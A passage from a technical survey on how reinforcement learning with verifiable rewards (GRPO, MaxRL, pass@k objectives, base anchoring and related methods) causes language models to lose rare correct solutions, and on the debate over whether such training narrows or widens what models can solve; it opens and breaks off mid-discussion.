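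Guo and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach and got good results. They train the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a majority solution, and they mildly penalize minority solutions. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 34.4% without the penalty and 31.4% for TTRL. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 54.6%, 53.7% and 52.7%. Most minority answers are wrong, so discouraging them can raise average accuracy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some may be right, and describe the penalty as a way to keep minority solutions from becoming more probable than they were initially. But its formula keeps lowering their probability even below that initial level, so correct minority solutions could still become less common.

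Other methods use information that doesn't depend on the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers and can overturn a popular wrong one. In *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), a model that handles both text and images invents practice problems similar to the test question. The model chooses each answer first and then creates an image to match it, so it gets a training label without solving the original problem. Across 17 benchmarks, SIMIT's average relative improvement was 7.2%, compared with 0.6% for TTRL.

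Shen and colleagues train a grader on a limited set of problems with known answers, concentrating on wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. During training on new problems, the grader checks the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one, and if it rejects both, no solution gets a reward. Single-sample accuracy was higher than with majority voting in all nine configurations. The method also recovered some lost solutions. Compared with vote training, pass@32 rose from 77.5% to 92.5% for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC 2023 and from 67.0% to 85.9% for Llama on MATH-500, but it fell slightly in two other configurations.

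The grader can select a correct answer only if it comes first or second in the vote. In the worked example, a set of 32 solutions has a 27% chance of including the valid route. When it does, the route usually appears once, alongside about 16 copies of the familiar mistake and various other errors. The valid answer would rarely be the clear runner-up, so the grader would almost never check it.

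## How reinforcement learning with a correct checker loses rare solutions

A correct checker, as in RLVR, doesn't reward a wrong answer, even when most of the model's attempts agree on it. Rare correct solutions can still disappear, because the checker scores only what the model happens to write, and any probability that one solution gains must come from others.

### Rewards relative to a group

For each problem, GRPO samples a group of rollouts, which are trajectories written during training for the checker to score. The score that each rollout gets relative to its group, described in the previous section, is called its advantage,

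A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is 1 if rollout i is correct and 0 otherwise.

With one success in eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. If seven of the eight succeed, each success gets only +0.38. A rare success therefore gets seven times the advantage of a routine one, but only if the model generates it.

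If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero, so the group gives no training signal. For the valid route in the worked example, which has probability 0.01, this happens in 92% of groups.

On average, training on a problem still raises its success rate, p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that GRPO's expected update follows the gradient of p, multiplied by a weight of about 1/√(p(1 − p)) when groups are large, which is positive however small p is. Rare solutions can therefore disappear either because training raises a problem's success rate while concentrating probability on the most common correct solution, or because updates on other problems lower the success rate.

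### When common solutions crowd out rare ones

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one with probability 0.20 and one with probability 0.01. Eight rollouts include the common solution 83% of the time and the rare one 8% of the time. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that this leads to a selection bias, in which training is more likely to raise the probability of a correct solution if it was more probable at the start. The paper also proves a reinforcement bias, in which each correct solution gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had if training rewards every correct solution.

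Their analysis uses the objective from the previous section, with its penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. At β = 1, it gives these results:

| | Common solution | Rare solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% |
| After training that rewards both | 40% | 2% |
| After training that rewards only the common one | 40% | 0.74% |

Reinforcement bias does little harm by itself. The common solution rises from 20% to 40% and the rare one from 1% to 2%, so the rare solution also becomes easier to sample. It loses probability only if training fails to sample it.

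Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If a problem's total success rate is μ and its rare correct solutions have a combined probability of τ, a group of N rollouts produces an update but misses all the rare solutions with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

For the two solutions above, μ is 0.21 and τ is 0.01.

| Rollouts per group | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
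|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an update that misses the rare solution | 32% | 77% | 83% | 72% | 53% | 8% |

The risk of losing a rare solution is highest at intermediate group sizes, which developers commonly use, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution. In a simulation with 10,000 correct actions among 128,000, Plyusov and colleagues found that the total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it concentrated on a small subset of them. When they trained a language model, groups of eight gave higher pass@1 on AIME 2025 than groups of two but lower pass@256. Larger groups also produce updates more often, so part of that difference may be due to more training.

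Selection bias alone can't explain a drop in pass@k. In the last row of the first table, the chance of a correct answer rises from 21% to 41%, so pass@k improves at every k even though the rare solution becomes less likely. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes with exactly one correct path each, where common solutions can't displace rare ones, and found that pass@k could still fall.

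### Rank bias in theorem proving

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied GRPO on Lean proofs, where a model can't be rewarded for guessing a final answer. They trained a proof-writing model on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, GRPO raised pass@1 through pass@16, but at large k the trained model did worse than the original.

Improving pass@k at large k requires raising the probability of solutions that the model writes about once in k attempts. Suppose training multiplies each success rate by 1.2. If a problem was solved once in 512 attempts, its pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. A problem solved half the time gains nothing measurable, because its pass@512 is already practically 100%.

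To see which proofs GRPO reinforced, He, Fried and Welleck took the correct proofs written for the first 800 training theorems and ranked each group's proofs by their probability under the original model. They then checked whether training had raised each proof's probability. It usually had for the most probable correct proofs and almost never had for the least probable ones, a pattern they call rank bias.

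These proofs had appeared in training and earned a reward, so selection bias, which concerns solutions that training never sampled, doesn't explain the result. The formula for the advantage doesn't explain it either, since it treats all correct proofs in a group alike. He, Fried and Welleck suspect the optimizer, and they reproduced the effect in a small network that chose among 128 actions. But they compared the original model with the final one, so updates on later theorems could also have lowered the probability of the rare proofs.

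One remedy was to take more gradient steps on each batch. GRPO stops reinforcing a rollout once its probability has risen by a set fraction, a rule called clipping. After the first step pushes the common proofs past that limit, later steps mainly reinforce the rare ones. Taking two or three steps per batch improved pass@k at large k, but each extra step added about 70 seconds to a batch that had taken about 190 seconds.

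### How training on one problem affects another

The model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update for one can change its behavior on the rest. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines two problems as interfering negatively if a small update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other. This happens when the gradients of the two success rates, ∇p, have a negative inner product.

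Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence that such effects reduce variety on problems the model hasn't solved. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics questions, drawing 16 solutions to each question in every pass through the data. They then compared the number of questions each model had solved at least once after t passes with the number its base model solved using 16t samples per question. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually overtook it.

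An unsolved question gives no reward signal. If training on other questions didn't affect how the model answers it, the model would keep answering as the base model does, and training couldn't fall behind the base model. Song, Kempe and Munos also counted the different final answers sampled so far and found fewer during training than from the base model, including on unsolved questions. They conclude that the loss of variety on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones. Different answers aren't the same as different strategies, but a model that stops trying new answers to an unsolved question is less likely to find the right one.

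Shared weights can also help. In the Lean experiment, which made only one pass through the theorems, the model proved 7,860 of the 9,600 during GRPO training, while the original model proved 7,707 with the same number of attempts. Each theorem was new to the model when it came up, so practice on earlier theorems must have helped. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but many passes through the same questions may eventually turn this benefit into a loss.

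### The two-mode account

Zhou combines missing rewards and shared weights in one account of why pass@k falls. In this model, each problem has a correct family of trajectories with total probability w and an incorrect family with the rest. A group of rollouts can turn out in four ways:

- **No successes:** The group gives no signal. It doesn't reward the wrong family, but it doesn't help the correct one either.
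- **One success:** The update favors the correct family. With w = 0.01 and eight rollouts, this happens in about 7% of groups.
- **Several successes and some failures:** The correct family gets steady support, so sharpening is safe.
- **All successes:** The group again gives no signal, but the model already solves the problem.

While a boundary problem goes through many groups in a row without a success, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights and making the model more certain. If these updates make the correct family too improbable to sample before training has reinforced it, the problem may never provide a training signal again.

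The objective itself doesn't call for this loss. If training could evaluate the reward over every possible trajectory, the penalized optimum from the previous section would have a success rate of

w·e^(1/β) / (w·e^(1/β) + 1 − w).

This is always higher than w. A success rate of 1% would rise to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 99.6% at β = 0.1. The loss must therefore come from training on small samples with shared weights.

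Zhou assumes for simplicity that training ends with the model using only the correct family if w is above some threshold, and only the wrong one if w is below it. At w = 0.01, ending with only the correct family would raise pass@256 by 8 points, while ending with only the wrong one would lower it by 92. This doesn't prove that GRPO leads to the wrong family, and Zhou didn't measure the threshold or track the loss across checkpoints.

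### Anchoring boundary problems to the base model

Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, checks separately for each problem whether sharpening is safe. The method draws eight solutions from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO updates. Otherwise, for that problem, the method drops the GRPO loss and penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. It repeats the draw every 100 steps, which adds about 1% to the number of solutions generated. In the worked example, all eight draws would miss the valid route 92% of the time, so the method would usually protect the problem from sharpening.

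Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter model on olympiad-level problems with eight rollouts per problem, using three random seeds.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

GRPO lowers pass@256 by only 0.8 points overall, about as much as the results vary between seeds. Anchoring produces a clearer gain of nearly 4 points in pass@1 and nearly 5 in pass@256, and this gain appeared with every seed.

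In a separate analysis of 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary problems by 39 points, while anchoring left it about 2 points above the base model. This fits the prediction that losses concentrate on boundary problems, but the size of the boundary effect is uncertain because some of the supporting counts conflict. Zhou reports that GRPO lost 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, yet gives only 201 such losses across all problems, so the two figures can't both be plain counts from the same set.

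Zhou also ran several alternatives once each:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 |
| GRPO stopped after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% | −16 |
| GRPO with a penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 |
| GRPO with a bonus for entropy | 22.9% | 70.8% | −13 |
| Protecting a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% | −24 |
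| Leaving out the problems that anchoring protects | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 |
| Base anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 |

Stopping training early kept the full gain in pass@1 and avoided more than half of the boundary loss, which means that much of this loss occurred late in training.

Leaving out the protected problems also avoided most of the loss, which is hard to explain with the two-mode account. If these problems give almost no signal and updates on other problems cause the loss, leaving them out should change little. Perhaps the few successes on these problems were often lucky answers, which GRPO would have rewarded with its largest advantages. The experiment had only one run per alternative, which is too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

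Zhou describes anchoring as a way to preserve solutions, not to find new ones. On problems that the base model almost never solved, anchoring found no more correct solutions than GRPO did.

### Giving hard problems more weight

Changing how much each problem counts in training can also protect rare solutions. Plyusov and colleagues multiply every advantage in a problem's group of rollouts by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of those rollouts that succeeded, so problems the model already solves reliably have little influence. With a 7-billion-parameter model and groups of eight rollouts, this raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% for GRPO, and by 3 to 4 points for two related algorithms. It preserved or improved pass@1 and needed no additional rollouts.

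Developers can also train for pass@k directly. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, its gradient for a single problem is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

As Barakat and colleagues point out, this is the ordinary pass@1 gradient times a positive number. For any one problem, training for pass@k therefore pushes in the same direction as training for pass@1. The two differ in how much weight they give each problem. At k = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time.

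Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning, or MaxRL, instead maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …,

so this objective combines pass@k for every k. With N rollouts, training can include only about the first N terms. In practice, developers divide r_i − mean(r) by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. One success in eight then gets an advantage of +7, and each success among seven gets +0.14, so the rare success counts 49 times as much, compared with 7 times under GRPO.

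The table compares the objectives in a simplified case where each problem's success rate depends on a single adjustable number, its log-odds, and training uses groups of eight. It gives the expected push on the log-odds for a problem solved 1% of the time and for one solved half the time. Only the ratio of these two values is comparable between rows, because developers can rescale any objective by changing the learning rate.

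| Objective | Solved 1% of the time | Solved 50% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| GRPO | 0.026 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| GRPO weighted by (1 − s) | 0.022 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| MaxRL | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| pass@8 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 4.7 |

With groups of 128 rollouts, the ratio rises to 0.16 for GRPO and 1.4 for MaxRL. More rollouts therefore change what MaxRL optimizes, while for plain expected reward they only reduce noise. Pass@8 has the highest ratio mainly because it gives almost no weight to the problem that the model already solves half the time.

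### What pass@k training gains and costs

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the exact optimum for pass@k with a penalty of strength β. It is the same as the optimum for ordinary rewards if each problem has its own penalty strength,

β_eff = β / [k(1 − p*)^(k−1)],

where p* is the problem's success rate at the optimum. The starting success rate p_ref determines p* through

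k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β · log{ p*(1 − p_ref) / [p_ref(1 − p*)] }.

For β = 1, solving this equation gives the following results:

| Success rate before training | Optimum for pass@1 | Optimum for pass@4 | β_eff for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 12.7% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 57.6% | 3.3 |

The pass@4 objective weakens the penalty on the hard problem and strengthens it on the easier one. This results in a higher success rate on the hard problem but a smaller gain on the easier one.

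Matrenok and colleagues use the formula in a method called KAPPO. Before training, they estimate each problem's success rate from a fixed set of samples and calculate the problem's penalty strength, or an equivalent change to its reward. An existing algorithm can then train toward pass@k with as few as one new solution per problem at each step. In their comparison, KAPPO matched *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), a method that needs at least k new solutions per problem. The initial estimates added at most 5% to training time.

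They trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on AIME 2026, whose problems appeared after both models did. Training with k above 1 usually improved pass@1 less than pass@1 training did, but it led to higher scores when the models had more attempts. Results on programming problems were similar.

Barakat and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@1 to interference between problems. Training for pass@k emphasizes hard problems. If updates that help with those problems lower success on many easier ones, average pass@1 can fall while pass@k rises. In Gai and colleagues' comparison, one pass@k method slightly raised pass@64 on mathematics but lowered pass@1, and its training collapsed on an arithmetic puzzle.

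Training for pass@k doesn't always lower pass@1. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, a model trained for pass@1 on hard visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 stalled, while one trained for pass@k kept improving and also reached a higher pass@1. A model that rarely solves anything in the training set has few easy successes to lose.

MaxRL also did well on both pass@1 and pass@k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts each. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in pass@1. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. When a perfect checker picked out the correct solution, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

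MaxRL's main drawback was slower progress at first. In a test that trained a small model on grade-school problems for up to 50 epochs, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. By then GRPO's pass@k had fallen far below the base model's, while MaxRL's had stayed above the base model's for much of training.

### Favoring unlikely correct solutions

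The methods in the previous two sections weight problems by how often the model solves them, so they treat all correct solutions to a problem alike. They do nothing extra to preserve a rare strategy for a problem that the model usually solves another way. Other methods reward correct solutions more when the model is less likely to produce them.

He, Fried and Welleck rank the rollouts in a group of G from most to least probable, starting at rank 0, and set the reward for a correct one to

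r_i = 1 − 0.25 · (G − rank_i)/G.

In a group of 32, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable rollout and 0.99 if it is the least probable, while incorrect proofs still get 0. Combined with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model and two gradient steps per batch, this reward reversed the rank bias, making training more likely to reinforce rare proofs than common ones. The model proved 8,065 of the 9,600 theorems during training, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO. Pass@k improved substantially at large k but fell slightly at k = 1 and k = 2. The stronger penalty alone kept pass@k from falling but hardly improved it.

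A larger run gave mixed results. On the held-out theorems, the new model reached a pass@128 of 88.8%, compared with 87.5% for an existing prover trained with GRPO. On a standard benchmark, it scored 50.6% and the existing prover scored 51.2%. Both differences are about as large as the measurement error.

Differential smoothing, the method that Gai and colleagues propose, uses likelihood directly:

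- For a correct solution y, the advantage becomes A − γ_p · log π(y).
- For an incorrect one, it becomes A + γ_n · log π(y).

Log-likelihoods are negative, so unlikely correct solutions get a larger bonus and unlikely mistakes get a larger penalty. With γ_p = 0.03, one of the settings used, a correct solution with probability 0.01 gets an advantage only 0.09 higher than one with probability 0.20. But whole trajectories can differ by tens of units in log-likelihood, which makes the bonus as large as the advantage itself. As written, the formula also gives longer correct solutions a larger bonus, because they tend to have lower likelihoods.

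Treating correct and incorrect solutions differently addresses a weakness of general entropy bonuses, which also encourage variety in mistakes. More variety helps only if enough of the new solutions are correct. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus lowered pass@8 by 6% on mathematics problems, for which they counted an average of 3.7 different correct solutions, but raised it by 3.4% on an arithmetic puzzle with an average of 15.7 correct solutions.

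On five mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than GRPO on pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points higher on pass@64. Gai and colleagues also compared both methods with the base model at very large k, and the table gives the differences in points.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 | k = 2,048 | k = 4,096 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | +0.7 | −2.6 | −3.8 |
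| Differential smoothing | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

GRPO fell behind the base model only after more than 2,000 attempts, so an evaluation that stopped at 256 would have shown only gains. Its losses in this test were therefore limited to problems that the base model solves less than about once in a thousand attempts, and some of those successes may be guesses.

In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) favor unexpected choices within correct solutions. They run the model twice, once normally and once with a correct solution shown to it. In successful rollouts, they give more weight to tokens that had a higher probability when the model wasn't shown the solution. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method reached 63.3% pass@16 on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for GRPO, though the two tied at 33.3% on another competition.

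Their theory gives a reason for caution about the tokens that gain weight. If seeing a correct solution has the same effect as knowing that the attempt will succeed, these are the tokens after which success was less likely than average. Some may begin valid but difficult routes, but others may be detours from which the model later recovered.

Pass@k can't show whether such methods preserve different strategies. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) comes closer by counting the distinct successful strategies each method produces. Its own method, which strengthens surprising successes and softens the penalty for some failures, produced more such strategies than the other exploration methods tested.

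### Learning when no attempt succeeds

All the reward methods described so far can make a rare solution common only after the model has found it, and none of them directs the search toward solutions it hasn't found. If every rollout fails, neither MaxRL nor GRPO gives a signal, and a bonus for unlikely correct solutions has nothing to reward. The exact optimum for pass@k has the same limit, since it only multiplies the probabilities the starting model already assigns.

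They may still lead to new solutions indirectly, because what the model learns on one problem can help with another. This may explain why pass@k training got past the point where pass@1 training stalled on the visual puzzles, and why MaxRL's pass@k rose above the base model's. Base anchoring has less scope for this because it deliberately limits how much the model changes on the hardest problems.

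Song, Kempe and Munos reward the search itself. For each question, their method counts how often training has sampled each final answer and adds a bonus based on

min(1, 1/√n) − b,

where n is the number of times the answer has come up and b is a constant. With b = 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers seen fewer than four times and negative for those seen more often. It works even if every rollout is wrong.

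Suppose each route in the worked example leads to a different answer. After ten groups of eight, the familiar mistake would have appeared about 40 times and would get a bonus of about −0.34, while any answer appearing for the first time would get +0.5. The method doesn't distinguish the valid route from the other 49 rare ones, but it shifts probability from the familiar mistake to all of them. This makes the model more likely to sample the valid route, which the checker can then reward.

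Without the constant b, models solved more training questions but didn't consistently score better on new ones. Song, Kempe and Munos suspect that this version encouraged the models to revisit wrong answers too often. Subtracting b improved test pass@k over GRPO at nearly every k in most settings. Another version penalizes repeated answers within a group. It raised the number of different answers in eight attempts at an unsolved question from 4.8 to 5.4 and preserved pass@k better at the end of training, but it solved fewer training questions than the version that counts past answers.

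Counting answers is practical here because the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a typical question, even over many samples. The bonus is the same for two strategies that lead to the same answer, and it doesn't apply directly to tasks such as proofs, where there is no short final answer to count.

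## Whether reinforcement learning narrows or widens what a model can solve

A single training run can make one correct solution too rare to sample and another common enough to find. Pass@k over a whole benchmark measures only the net effect, and researchers disagree about what a net loss means. Much of the dispute goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't teach it to solve new ones.

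### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They gave both models in each pair the same prompts, used the same temperature, and sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level math and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models trained with stronger recipes started with leads of up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but their base models eventually passed them too.

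Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read solutions by hand. They checked the grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results followed the same pattern as the mathematics results, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

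The base and trained models also solve almost the same problems. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of about 50 programming problems, four were solved only before training and one only after.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Their evidence is that the base model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can stay low even when the base model would almost never write the solution. If a 600-token solution depends on one choice that the base model makes once in a million attempts, that choice raises the perplexity by only about 2%.

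Longer training made the loss larger. These are the results for GRPO on 821 held-out olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first two rows match, to the decimal, the figures Zhou reports for the base model and GRPO. The two papers may share models or data, so they are probably not independent evidence.

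The crossing doesn't always occur, even within this study. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models still scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the olympiad-level problems, three scored higher than the base model and three lower, all within about two points of it.

Lower variety explains at most part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, which is called distillation, did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues therefore see the limit as a weakness of current RLVR, and suggest overcoming it with better exploration and longer interaction with an environment.

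### The overtraining reply

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but deny that this shows a failure to learn. Their argument starts from how quickly pass@k saturates. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Raising the success rate on a problem from 1/8 to 1 adds nothing measurable to this metric, but the updates that raise it keep concentrating probability on the solutions the model samples most often. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this overtraining, meaning training on a problem after it has stopped contributing to the metric.

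RLVR commonly uses eight rollouts per problem, and GRPO gives no training signal when all eight fail. If even one succeeds, the problem's pass@256 is probably already close to 1. Nearly all of GRPO's updates therefore go to problems with little room to improve on this metric. Pass@256 would tend to fall under such training even if the model were also learning to solve new problems.

A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes. The share of problems it solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the 5th and 20th pass, average first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

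The saturation argument is weaker for boundary problems, because one success in eight attempts doesn't mean the true success rate is 1/8. In the worked example, a few groups contain a success even though the true rate is 1%, and doubling that rate would raise pass@256 from 92% to 99.4%. Updating on one of those rare successes is therefore quite valuable, although it would be overtraining under the simple version of the argument.

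### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

A falling average could hide gains on some problems, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked each problem individually. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 samples was correct. On three held-out benchmarks, the base model failed on 265 problems. After two passes through the training data, the trained model solved 70 of them, or 26%. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

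Some of these changes are sampling noise. A model that hadn't changed at all would also solve 26% of the 265 problems on a second try if its success rate on them were about one in 800. The researchers calculate how likely chance is to produce a given entry. If a problem has no correct samples before training and c afterward, and its success rate hasn't changed, the probability that all c successes fall in the second set is

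C(256, c) / C(512, c).

This probability is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Of the 70 early entries, 27 had at least two correct samples and only 3 had at least five. Of the 38 problems still solved at the end, 3 had at least five and one had at least ten, which would almost never happen by chance.

The study is good evidence that RLVR loses solvable problems, but weaker evidence that it gains many. If training changed nothing, about as many problems should enter the solvable set as leave it. Chance can't explain 152 exits against 38 entries, though it might explain most of the entries. The base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times each. Until someone reports a second set of 256 samples from the untrained model, we won't know how many problems enter or leave the set without any training.

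### Training on problems with no observed success

If the overtraining account is right, updates on unsolved problems should raise pass@256 and updates on solved ones should lower it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this by training only on problems that the model solved a given number of times in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

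To learn from a group with no correct solutions, training needs a different reward. Their method gives every wrong solution −1 and doesn't subtract the group average, so training shifts probability from the mistakes the model sampled to other solutions. In the worked example, if training halves the familiar mistake's probability and the other routes share the difference in proportion, the valid route rises from 1% to 1.5%. This happens even if the model never samples the valid route, but each of the 49 other wrong routes rises just as much.

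Many of the problems with no successes are ones the base model can already solve with enough attempts. Even when a problem has a pass@256 of 99%, eight attempts will all fail 87% of the time. The gain may therefore come largely from making rare solutions more common, which would be useful but wouldn't show that the model had learned to solve anything new.

Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much an increase in its success rate should still improve pass@k. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, updates that belief after m successes in n rollouts, and averages the slope of pass@k over the result:

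u(m) = E[k(1 − p)^(k−1)], with p ~ Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1).

The main experiments use n = 8 and k = 16. With these values, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0, one with a single success gets 2.1, one with two gets 0.66 and one with three gets 0.19. The method skips problems with four or more successes. Because it keeps problems with one success, it avoids most of the difficulty with boundary problems described above. The researchers combine the gating with an existing method, W-RF, which reduces the reward for correct solutions to 0.3 so that training relies more on suppressing mistakes.

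The results on AIME 2025 show the tradeoff clearly. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm without GRPO's scaling of rewards within groups.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| REINFORCE | 10.4% | 15.7% | 22.7% | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| W-RF | 9.4% | 18.7% | 29.4% | 40.6% | 53.3% |
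| Boundary gating | 9.9% | 20.7% | 32.0% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

GRPO improved first-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@256, while gating improved both. With 30 problems, the pass@256 scores correspond to 16 solved by the base model, 14 after GRPO and 19 with gating. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in any given 256, so chance alone could shift these counts by two or three problems.

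Results on the larger benchmarks are more modest. Gating matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5% on 675 olympiad problems and scored 81.1% on Minerva, 0.2 points above the base model. REINFORCE fell to 68.7% and 72.4%, respectively. Gating thus prevented a substantial loss on both benchmarks, but there is hardly any sign that it widened the set of problems the model could solve.

Much simpler changes also recovered most of the loss. On the olympiad problems, W-RF ended at 73.7% in one comparison. Stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 gave 77.4%, and skipping problems with six or more successes gave 77.2%. Early stopping lowered first-attempt accuracy by 2.2 points, and skipping lowered it by 0.6. All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, one training set and a single run per method, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues say the account still needs testing at larger scale.

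Models can also learn from unsolved problems using solutions from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sort problems by how many attempts the model needs. They fine-tune the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, and then apply GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base model across five models, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. This widened what the models could solve much more clearly than gating did, but the teacher supplied ideas that the models may have lacked. The result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, and is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

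### Requiring sound reasoning

The crossing curves don't measure reasoning if the base model's extra successes at large k are mostly lucky. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing a 32-billion-parameter base model with its RLVR version on CoT-Pass@k, which counts a right answer only if a judge model approves the steps. The base model caught up on plain pass@k, as usual, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

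They also explain why rewards for answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability a, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability b, and a share s of solutions is sound. In a large group, the average advantage of a sound solution under GRPO is

(1 − s)(a − b) / σ,

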